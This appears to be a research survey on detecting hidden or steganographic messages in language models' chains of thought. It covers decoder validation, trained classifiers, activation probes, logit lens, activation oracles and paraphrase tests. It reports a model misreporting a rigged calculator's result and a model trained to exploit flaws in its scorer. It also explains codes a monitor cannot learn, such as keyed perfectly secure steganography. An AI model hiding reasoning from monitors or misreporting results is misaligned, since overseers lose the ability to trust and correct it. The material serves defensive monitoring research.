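Rules are easy to undercount because what looks like one method can contain many. When Tailor and colleagues' checking program looked for binary digits in word lengths, it applied 32 rules. These covered every combination of reading odd lengths as ones or zeros, starting from one of eight positions, and splitting the text into words in one of two ways.

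Letting the decoder adjust parts of the code is an even bigger problem. In Karpov's code, ten letters stand for ten digits, and there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them. Karpov estimates that if the pairing is fixed in advance, ordinary English matches a given digit about 6% of the time and a four-digit sequence about once in 100,000. But a decoder that can choose the pairing afterwards can read any four sentences that start with different letters from the list as any four different digits, so a match found this way is not evidence of a hidden message.

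When the decoder is a language model, nobody can count the rules it tried, because it may consider and drop dozens of readings without writing them down. The investigator therefore has no reliable number by which to multiply the chance of an accidental match. Testing on the second pile of texts removes the need for that number. Once the investigator has fixed the rule, a wrong rule has one chance in 256 of matching the next 8-bit secret, no matter how many alternatives the decoder considered earlier. In the example, about four wrong rules matched the first text by accident. The chance that any of them also matches a second text is about one in 65. The chance that any matches all three new texts is about one in four million, the same as for the 32-bit secret, because four texts with 8 bits each carry 32 bits in total.

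This works only if the secrets vary independently from text to text. If the hidden answer is always "yes", a rule that always returns "yes" will pass any number of tests.

It also requires something to check the decoded message against. With planted messages, this is the payload. With a real chain of thought, the investigator needs a fact that the message should match, such as the true side of the coin after each flip or an action the model takes later. Judging whether the output looks meaningful is a much weaker test. If 20 of the 256 possible values would look meaningful to an investigator, 1,000 wrong rules will produce about 78 meaningful-looking messages.

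A rule that passes a test on new texts with enough bits is very unlikely to have passed by luck, but one that fails may still be partly right. Because Karpov's pairing changed with every trial, a complete rule recovered from one answer would fail on the next, even though both contained a message. Only the instruction to read the first letter of each sentence would still work. Before discarding a rule, it's worth checking whether part of it still works, then testing that part on another new set of texts.

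### When the decoder finds nothing

A decoder model sometimes finds no message because it did not attempt to decode the text. An investigator should record empty replies like GPT-5's as missing results. Counting them as "no message" would make a text seem less likely to contain one just because its cipher led the model not to attempt decoding.

Tests with planted messages can show how much a failure to find a message should lower the estimated probability that a text contains one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a text hides a phrase by one of the six methods in the hint experiment, and that Claude never reports a phrase when there isn't one. Without the hint, Claude missed 67 of 72 phrases, so a failure lowers the probability only to 48%. With the hint, it missed 15 of 72, so a failure lowers the probability to 17%. These figures apply only to the six methods tested.

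Research on subliminal learning suggests that text can also carry information that no reader would recognise as a message. In these experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" that starts from the same underlying model and trains on this data sometimes picks up the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, reproduced the effect with animal preferences on seven new kinds of task, none of which involved animals. Without knowing the trait in advance, they could identify it by comparing how several training runs had changed the student, rather than by reading the data.

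Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. Even if that is right, the number lists influenced some students without containing any mention of cats for a decoder to find. A decoder trained on texts whose secrets the investigator already knows may pick up patterns that a prompted model misses, because the trained decoder doesn't have to put the rule into words.

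## Training a decoder on texts whose secret is known

To train a decoder, an investigator needs many texts, each paired with the value it may be hiding. Anyone who can run the suspected model can produce these pairs. The investigator puts a private value in the prompt, such as a four-letter password or a yes-or-no fact about the user, asks for something unrelated, and labels the answer with the value. A few thousand runs produce enough pairs to train a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one, so the investigator doesn't have to guess how the model encodes the value.

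This method doesn't work for a single suspicious text from a model that the investigator can't run. It can also fail if the model hides values only in response to prompts of a certain form, so the test prompts should closely resemble the case that raised the suspicion.

Researchers already train similar decoders to recover prompts. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes a decoder that reconstructs an unknown prompt from a set of answers to it. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained theirs from scratch on text they generated with the target model. These decoders work on ordinary answers that contain no hidden code, because text depends on its prompt and a classifier will use any such dependence. Recovering a secret that was in the prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model hid a message in its text.

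### From labelled texts to a score

Suppose the private value is 0 or 1. A basic test has five steps:

1. Write 500 prompts and run the model on each one several times with each value.
2. Put every answer to 400 of the prompts in a training set and every answer to the other 100 in a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the value from the answer alone.
4. Compare its accuracy on the test set with chance.
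5. Repeat the whole procedure with a clean model, one that nobody suspects of hiding anything.

Splitting the training and test sets by prompt matters because a model often answers the same prompt in nearly the same words. If the investigator split the answers at random, near-copies would land in both sets, and the classifier could score well by recognising them. If the secret has many possible values, keeping some of them out of training is also worthwhile. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) used four-letter secrets, of which there are 456,976, and no secret appeared in both sets.

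With 200 test answers and two equally likely values, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 3.5 percentage points, so 55% could easily be luck. With 2,000 answers it falls to 1.1 points. (Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

Chance accuracy is also not always 50%. In ASCII, three of the eight bits are the same for every lower-case letter, and some of the others take one value more often than the other. If the letters are random, a program that ignores the text and always guesses the more common value at each position gets 71% of the bits right.

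### Differences that come with the prompt

A classifier can score well on texts that hide nothing. Suppose the investigator mostly used the value 1 with requests for travel advice and 0 with requests for recipes. A classifier could then predict the value from place names, even if the model had ignored the value. Length can cause the same problem. If 80% of the prompts with a 1 ask for long answers and 80% of those with a 0 ask for short ones, counting words gives the right value about 80% of the time.

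The same mistake has affected research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. According to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), a classifier with no access to the model should do no better than chance, but it beats chance on existing test sets. In some of these sets, for example, the texts from outside the training data are newer than the texts from inside it. An investigator can run a similar check by training a classifier on the prompts with the private values removed. If it beats chance, the remaining text of the prompts is enough to help predict the values.

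Running every prompt with every value, as in step 1, fixes this because each topic and each requested length then occurs equally often with 0 and 1. *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses a related design, comparing completions of "He likes koalas. His favorite food is..." with completions of the second sentence alone. Any systematic difference must come from the mention of koalas. That mention influenced the answer even when the prompt said that Henry liked koalas and asked about Michael's favourite food. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues had already found this effect, which they call semantic leakage, in 13 models in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024).

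Matched prompts remove differences caused by the prompt, but not those caused by the value itself. If a model writes longer answers whenever the value is 1, the classifier will still detect the difference in length. That difference could be a code or an ordinary side effect, and only a comparison with a clean model can help tell which.

### What a clean model gives away

Clean models can reveal a secret even when told to hide it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. Each model then read two of its own stories, written with different secrets, and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Five of the seven picked correctly 64% to 79% of the time. No story contained the secret word, but one model given "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A score of 79%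 from a suspected model would therefore not be unusual on this test.

When the models had instructions to avoid anything associated with the word, most scores fell well below 50%. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate and speeds down a road. GPT-5.4 picked the right story only 9% of the time. A trained classifier would learn from the labels to reverse such choices.

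The clean model has to closely resemble the suspected one. Among Meta's Llama models, Holtzman and West found no leakage at 3 or 8 billion parameters but a score of 84% at 70 billion, so using a small clean model as the baseline for a large suspected one would make ordinary leakage look like a code. The best choice is usually an earlier version of the same model, from before the training that raised the suspicion.

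The task and the position of the secret should match too. Moving the secret from the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, to the user's message raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 78% to 94%. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because models reuse them. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Random strings of letters are probably safer test values than words because they don't suggest a theme for a story.

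### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the classifier's accuracy against the number of pairs in its training set. Suppose a code assigns 0 or 1 to every word, and each word in the text carries one digit of the payload. The classifier can learn a word's digit only from examples that contain the word. Once it has learned the digits for half of the words in the test texts, it gets those right and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. When it has learned 90% of them, its accuracy is 95%. If the curve for the suspected model rises like this on new prompts while the curve for the clean model stays flat, the suspected model very likely has a regular code.

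A flat curve is much harder to interpret. There may be no message, too few pairs, or the wrong kind of classifier. For example, a model could hide one bit by making the number of letters in its answer odd or even. Knowing all the words except one may reveal nothing about that bit, so a classifier that adds up evidence word by word will stay at about 50% accuracy no matter how many pairs it gets. Training the same classifier on planted messages shows which codes it can learn and how many pairs it needs.

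Longer texts may also help. The prompt decoder in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* needs a fairly large number of answers to perform well. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on 16 steps of a model's output. Giving it 32 steps at test time raised its prompt recovery by 5 to 27 points. Their decoder reads the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the text, so longer text alone could bring a smaller gain.

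### Payload recoverability

Westphal and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measure called payload recoverability, the best accuracy that any classifier in a chosen set achieves without the key to the code. It consists of two scores, one for predicting the payload bits from the tokens and one for predicting the secret from those bits. They fine-tuned open models from Meta and Mistral to take a four-letter secret in the prompt and hide it as 32 bits in the answer. They then trained four classifiers to predict the bits and two to predict the secret, and used the best result for each score. An earlier code called TrojanStego scored 100% on both, and their own code scored lower on both.

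Both scores are useful because a classifier can find a channel without recovering a complete secret. If it gets each bit right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 32 right only about 3% of the time. A low score applies only to the classifiers in the set. The researchers expect that someone without the key could still search for the rule, given many samples.

### Probes on internal activations

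An investigator with access to the model's internals can train a classifier on its activations as well as its text. Westphal and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a weighted sum of the activations. They collected 1,000 answers, each with a different secret, trained the probes on 800 and tested them on the other 200. They used a separate probe for each of the 32 tokens to predict the payload bit at that token.

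Probes on the final layer got 95–100% of the bits right for most of the fine-tuned models, but only about 60% for the original models, which had never learned the code. The appropriate baseline is therefore 60%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason the original models score above 50% is that the prompt contains the secret in plain text, which leaves traces in the activations of any model that processes it.

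The probes still worked when a quarter of the fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary instructions, with an accuracy of at least 96% in 15 of 16 configurations. However, the model computes its next token from the final layer, so if that token encodes the bit, a probe on that layer may be detecting only the choice of token.

Training a bit probe also requires already knowing the code, since the labels are the payload bits. Westphal and colleagues therefore trained another probe that needs only the secret and predicts the model's numerical representation of the secret's letters. They scored its predictions by cosine similarity, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. In one version of Llama with mixed training data, the score rose from 0.18 before fine-tuning to 0.51 after.

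As a control, the payload was scrambled so that nobody could recover the secret from the text, even with the key. The bit probes could then distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original in only three of eight cases, but the letter probe scored higher on the fine-tuned models than on the originals in every case except one version of Mistral's model. This suggests that probes can detect a hidden channel even when its message is unreadable.

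The experiment has two weaknesses. All 1,000 answers came from the same five prompts, so the scores don't show how well the probes would work on other prompts. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same prompts without a code. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to explain a jump from 60% to nearly 100% of the bits, but it might explain some of the smaller differences in the letter probe's scores.

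### Estimating a message's length without reading it

A trained program can sometimes estimate how long a message is without decoding any of it, which is called quantitative steganalysis in research on images. *From Blind to Quantitative Steganalysis* (Pevný, Fridrich and Ker, 2012) describes a general way to build such estimators. Statistical features are computed for images that contain known amounts of hidden data. A regression program, which predicts a number instead of a category, then learns to estimate from these features what share of an image the hiding method has changed. Longer messages usually require more changes, so the estimate indicates message length.

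Current versions use deep neural networks. The one Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich built in *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography* was off by an average of 0.074 bits per pixel on payloads of up to 1.5 bits per pixel. It could miss short messages because it did not respond until the payload reached an average of about 0.19 bits per pixel. A few unusual pixels could also make a clean image appear to contain a message.

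*TS-RNN* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that sorted machine-written sentences into six groups, from 0 to 5 hidden bits per word. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was about 0.9 for news and film reviews and about 0.8 for tweets. But the sentences came from a known hiding program that distorted the choice of words, and the researchers had thousands of examples at each rate. An investigator facing an unknown code has no such examples and has to estimate bits per token from a decoder's errors instead.

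### Codes that leave nothing to learn

A trained decoder cannot read some codes, no matter how many labelled texts it gets. In one such code, the sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit whose matching key bit is 1, and the receiver uses the key to undo the flips. Each scrambled bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message. For anyone without the key, the mutual information between the message and a text that encodes the scrambled bits is exactly zero, so a classifier trained on a million labelled texts will still perform at chance.

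*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) showed how to hide scrambled bits in text without changing its statistics. Suppose a model would write "firm" 75% of the time and "solid" 25% of the time. If the scrambled bit is 0, the sender writes "firm". If it is 1, the sender picks one of the two words at random. "Firm" then appears 50% + 25% = 75% of the time, as before. A receiver who sees "solid" knows that the bit is 1, while a receiver who sees "firm" knows only that 0 is twice as likely as 1. On average the word carries 0.31 bits, and later words can resolve the remaining uncertainty.

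They proved that a code leaves the statistics unchanged only if it matches scrambled bits to words in this way, and worked out which matching carries the most information. When they tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the difference between texts with and without a message was no larger than rounding error.

The proof assumes that the sender knows the exact probabilities of ordinary text and that nobody rewords the text on the way. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes the method as prone to some bit errors and too slow for practical use with a language model's full vocabulary.

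The sender also needs a new key for every message. A reused key flips the same positions every time, so the code becomes a fixed rule that a classifier could learn from labelled pairs. A model that leaves notes for itself in its chain of thought has no obvious source of new key bits, because its weights stay the same and everything else it reads is in the text. It could still use a fixed rule that is too complicated for any classifier the investigator can train.

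## Reading the message from the model's internal activity

A model that writes in cipher may still represent the plain meaning internally. To write "Albany" in cipher, for example, it probably has to represent the word itself somewhere in its layers and then convert it. An investigator who can run the model may be able to read the word from those layers without breaking the cipher. Several methods for doing this need no examples of what the model hides, unlike probes trained on labelled secrets.

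### The logit lens

At each position in a text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. After the last layer, the output layer turns the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying the output layer early, a technique known as the logit lens:

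1. Run the model on the text and pick a position, such as the middle of an enciphered word.
2. Copy the list of numbers as it stands after a middle layer.
3. Apply the output layer to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
4. Read off the token with the highest probability.

This works only to the extent that the middle layer stores information in the same form as the last layer, because the model's output layer learned to read the last layer. Readings from early layers are often nonsense.

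### A model that reasons in ROT-13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried the logit lens on a model that reasons in ROT-13. This cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". None of the open models they prompted could reason legibly in ROT-13, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii, so they fine-tuned one. To make 85,500 training examples, they collected answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, and converted the reasoning to ROT-13 while leaving the final answers in English.

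The fine-tuned model then answered 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that example, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its enciphered reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, allowing for small spelling errors. It got 72% of the final answers right.

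These scores are rough. Fang and Marks give no score for the original model, so it's unclear how much the cipher lowered them. Another language model wrote 45 of the 50 questions, and some of the listed answers are wrong. Elizabeth Blackwell, the first woman to receive a medical degree in America, was born in England, not New York, and the diplomat Ralph Bunche was born in Michigan, not Georgia.

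When the model was partway through an enciphered word, the logit lens often showed the word's English translation as the most likely token in the middle-to-late layers. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. At layer 40, the readings were mostly fragments and loosely related words. Fang and Marks compare this result with earlier findings that multilingual models pass through representations close to their dominant language when they write in another one.

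To get a transcript, they took the most likely token at every position and dropped repeats. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly improved on layer 58 alone, but discarding tokens with low scores helped a lot. Part of the transcript for the Sally Ride question reads "first American woman space she 198 s somewhere was she Ride born". They told a small model, Llama-8B, that the transcript was corrupted and asked it for a legible version. A larger model then rated from 0 to 10 how closely that version matched the real reasoning. The method never used the cipher's rule.

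Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as substantial, though their examples include errors. The reconstruction for Sally Ride has all the main steps right (Ride, California, Sacramento), but it also gives her year of birth, which, though correct, appears nowhere in the original reasoning.

Another question was about the birthplace of the US secretary of state in 2009. The model's written reasoning mentioned only Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama. The logit lens readings included both names, but also "Cond" several times near the start. Llama-8B turned these readings into a statement that Condoleezza Rice held the office under George W. Bush, then continued with Clinton's birthplace. Llama-8B invented the detail about Bush, but "Cond" may not have been an error, because Rice was secretary of state until January 2009 and the model may have represented her name before it wrote Clinton's.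 If so, the lens picked up something that the written reasoning left out, and the grading counted it as a mistake. The raw readings are therefore worth keeping alongside any tidied version.

Fang and Marks also searched for particular concepts. They recorded the model's activations for "Sally Ride" in plain English and compared them with its activations during the enciphered reasoning. The two were most similar where the reasoning was about her. This worked best around layer 20, much earlier than the layers where the logit lens gives readable English. However, the investigator has to guess the concept first.

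### Why ROT-13 is an easy case

Each word in ROT-13 stands for exactly one English word, and the order stays the same, so it makes sense to read it word by word. The training also favoured English, because every example was a translation of English reasoning that the original model had written, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The easiest thing for the model to learn was presumably to keep reasoning in English and encipher the words at the end. Fang and Marks warn that reinforcement learning could produce a more complicated code and internal representations further from English.

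They did not test innocent-looking text, which poses a different problem. If a model hides a number in the opening of a pancake recipe, its middle layers also have to represent the recipe, and the most likely token will probably relate to pancakes. The number may rank lower, or be represented in a form that doesn't correspond to any token.

Newer lenses may help with some of this. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at a middle layer affect later computation, averages these estimates over many positions, and uses the result to translate the layer's activations into tokens. It does not assume that middle layers store information in the same form as the last one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly works by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. It showed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more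 reliably, although they present the result as preliminary.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing any tokens. They feed the numbers from their last layer straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. This reasoning leaves no text to decode, so an investigator has only the activations. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI. They built each design on two small language models, one with 124 million parameters and one with about a billion, and had every model take six latent steps before answering.

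On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the latent steps, so those steps may have contained no reasoning worth decoding. The models did need them on arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected calculation is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order as the most likely tokens when Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the latent steps.

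To repeat this at scale, they kept the ten most likely tokens at each step and had a program search them for the complete expected solution. The program started from the final answer and checked that the numbers needed to produce it appeared earlier. Depending on the model, it found a full solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the model had answered correctly. Ten tokens per step might be enough to match almost any solution, so they also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. The program found those only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries per problem.

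The higher figures depend on letting the program take numbers from the question as well as from the readings. Without that, the figures for three of the four models dropped to between 8% and 17%. These models stored the result of each calculation but not most of the numbers that went into it.

This search requires the investigator to know the solution already, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a second method on 460 problems. They treated the most likely whole number at each latent step as the result of a calculation, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each one by changing the question. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing the crossword time from 10 to 12 minutes should turn the 30 into 36. They made three such changes for each candidate calculation.

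With the most readable model, Coconut on the smaller base, this method produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when one successful change per step was enough, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on the larger base. A method that works on one model may therefore do much worse on a similar one.

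Changing the question is a good check because a number that appeared by coincidence would be unlikely to change in the predicted way. However, it shows only that the model computed the number. Showing that the model's answer depended on the number takes a different kind of test. Both designs learned from written-out solutions, which may be why their latent steps resemble written ones. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples could be much harder to read.

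### Activation oracles

The logit lens returns single tokens, which someone still has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from a copy of the model under investigation. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some of the questions were about instructions in the original prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. For the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the recorded position.

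One of their tests comes close to decoding a hidden message. It used a version of Llama trained to follow extra instructions without revealing them. The instructions were in base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like a random string of characters. The oracle recovered the secret from the activations 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations, which was based on the logit lens. In another test, the models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle scored 21% and the best earlier method 4%.

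Anthropic used a different kind of oracle when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. This oracle takes no question and writes a description of whatever activation it receives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle's description at the word "next", well before the message mentions vodka, already included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". Anthropic found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions named the right language long before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

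The cause was a fault in the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's "real" language from very slight cues. It still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". Nobody had hidden a message in this text, but the oracle pointed to something that shaped the model's answer and that a reader of the prompt would have missed.

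### Descriptions that may be invented

An oracle is a language model, so it can produce a fluent description that has little to do with the activation. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracle often guesses wrongly without indicating uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

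Anthropic's oracles come in pairs, which provides a partial safeguard. One model turns an activation into text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so a description with no information about the activation would score badly. But the reward doesn't require the sentences to be true or even readable.

The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training the pair on readable summaries. They then paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the wording probably contained little hidden information.

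Readable descriptions can still be false. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and old model, in the essay *how robust are natural language autoencoders*. The essay compares a pair trained in the normal way with a pair that started from deliberately false summaries. The normal pair's reconstructions captured 70% of the variation in the activations, and the second pair's captured 68%, even though 99.3% of the second pair's claims did not fit the text. Even for the normal pair, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward-based training.

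One possible reason is that the descriptions usually end by quoting the last token correctly, which seems to give the second model most of what it needs. Anthropic's oracle for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, even though its reconstruction was less accurate. According to the essay, 64% of its claims about a text's theme fitted, but only 24% of its claims about details did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any given sentence is true. This is a serious problem for reading hidden messages, because passwords and numbers are the kind of detail that oracles get wrong.

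Several checks make a description more credible:

- **Repetition.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree also reduces invention.
- **Open questions.** An oracle asked whether the user is Russian can guess from the question. One that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence.
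- **A second method.** In the language case, a separate tool that breaks activations into learned features found one for Russia, which also became active at the word "next".
- **Intervention.** Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and the oracle's description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description (and "carrot" to "cheese"), converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. In about half of the attempts, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

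A second method can also correct the interpretation that a description suggests. In another test of Opus 4.6, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model told the user that the calculator had returned 491. The oracle's description of the tokens just afterwards mentioned a deceptive response. Anthropic then traced which internal features had produced the number and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and used that result instead of the calculator's. The references to deception appeared only after the model had misreported the calculator's result, so Anthropic did not conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

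None of these checks helps when the oracle leaves something out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can express. Omissions can also depend on which layer the oracle reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An oracle that read a layer just before the midpoint detected the model's knowledge of those flaws, but oracles that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Researchers can plant messages to measure how often an oracle misses something.

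### Use in monitoring

Reading activations this way takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's oracle generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators have to choose which parts of a long chain of thought to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

Developers have a growing reason to use such tools anyway. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may catch less. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. But oracles still make many false claims, and Fraser-Taliente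 and colleagues suggest using them to generate hypotheses that other methods can test.

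## Changing the text to see whether behaviour depends on it

Recovering a message from a text, or a number from a model's activations, does not show that the model used it. An investigator can test whether it did by changing the text and seeing what the model does next. If the model behaves differently when the text is reworded with the same meaning, the original wording probably carried something beyond that meaning.

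### Sending a message and acting on it

Researchers who train artificial agents to communicate have run into the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game in which both players choose an action at the same time and receive rewards set by a payoff table that is redrawn at random every round. Before choosing, the players could send each other a symbol without any deduction from their rewards.

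A player's symbol can help predict its own next action even when the other player never sees that symbol. Lowe and colleagues used a score based on the mutual information between symbol and action, and in the smallest game it was 0.202, which suggested that the players were communicating. They then trained new players in a version that replaced every symbol with a random one before the other player saw it, so nobody could have been responding to the original symbols. The score was still 0.198. The same internal layers produced both the action and the symbol, so the symbol reflected the action by accident. When separate networks produced them, the score dropped to 0.028.

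Decoders, trained classifiers and probes all measure signalling. In a chain of thought, the same model is both sender and receiver, so listening means reading its own earlier text.

Lowe and colleagues measured how much a player listened by changing only the symbol it received in a given game and calculating how its choice of action changed. The symbol made almost no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

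Removing the messages would have been a worse test, because a neural network may fail on input unlike its training data even if the messages carried no information. Averaging over rounds can also hide a message's influence. Suppose a player always takes the other player's message into account, but the best response depends on that round's payoffs. Over many rounds, the player may take each action half the time whatever the message. The investigator therefore has to compare different messages in the same situation.

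### Five changes and what they test

For a chain of thought, the investigator usually stops the model before it answers, edits the text so far, and lets the model continue from the edited version.

| Change | What stays the same | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the text | The meaning | The answer depended on wording or formatting |
| Swap in a text written for another value | The style and the code | The answer follows the encoded value |
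| Corrupt one encoded value | Everything else | The model reads that value back and continues from it |
| Delete strange passages | The readable reasoning | Those passages contributed something |
| Replace the text with filler | Roughly the length | The answer needed the content of the text, and extra room to compute was not enough |

Swapping and corrupting give the clearest results because the investigator can predict a particular wrong answer. If the model's answer matches the other value, or is off by exactly the error the investigator introduced, it very likely came from the text. A worse answer after rewording or deletion is harder to interpret, since almost any damage to a text can make a model answer badly.

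A model's answers also vary between runs on the same text. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The investigator therefore has to rerun both the original and the edited text and compare how often each answer comes up.

### Rewording

In the best-known early rewording test, Lanham and colleagues (2023) reworded between 20% and 100% of the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model. According to Karpov, they found no steganographic reasoning, which is weak evidence that models of the time didn't use it. The experiment predates models trained to reason through long reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about current models.

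Rewording can lower accuracy even when the text hides no message, because the paraphraser may drop a step or blur a figure that the reasoning needs. It can also put the text into a style the model isn't used to, and the model may reason less well from it. An investigator can estimate both effects by rewording a clean model's chains of thought in the same way. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% for the suspected model and from 80% to 72% for the clean one, the paraphraser alone probably accounts for about 8 of the 10 points. Using the suspected model as its own paraphraser would keep the familiar style, but it might also keep the hidden code. Retraining the model on reworded text could also get it used to the new style, but would take much more compute.

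Rewording can also leave a code intact if the code is part of the text's meaning, as some were in the loan summaries of Anwar and colleagues. If the answer stays the same after rewording, that is therefore evidence only against codes that the paraphraser would have destroyed. Researchers can find out which codes those are by first planting a few messages and rewording them.

### Deleting text that nobody can read

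If part of a chain of thought looks like gibberish, the investigator can delete it and have the model answer from the rest. The worst gibberish from DeepSeek's R1 probably came from a badly configured host, nostalgebraist found, which makes R1 a weaker candidate for this test than it had seemed. Of the 60 most illegible answers from that host, 42 were wrong. On questions where its text was highly illegible on average, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% from a new host.

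In the discussion under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist points out that "the gibberish didn't help" can mean either that it was worse than the legible reasoning R1 could have written, or that it was no better than stopping as soon as the text became illegible. The comparison between hosts supports the first reading. Nostalgebraist suspects the second is roughly true as well, but did not test it. Deleting the gibberish would test it directly. Jozdien still thinks some of the original results suggest that the models got some use out of illegible text.

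Jozdien also used resampling, generating 100 answers to each of 100 questions and checking whether the more legible attempts were more often correct. Legibility and accuracy had very little relationship overall, but on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility.

This is hard to interpret because illegible text may make no difference to accuracy, or it may help on some questions and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel out in the average. Some of the rises and falls must also be due to chance. If half of a question's 100 attempts are legible and the model is right about half the time, the difference in accuracy between the two halves has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

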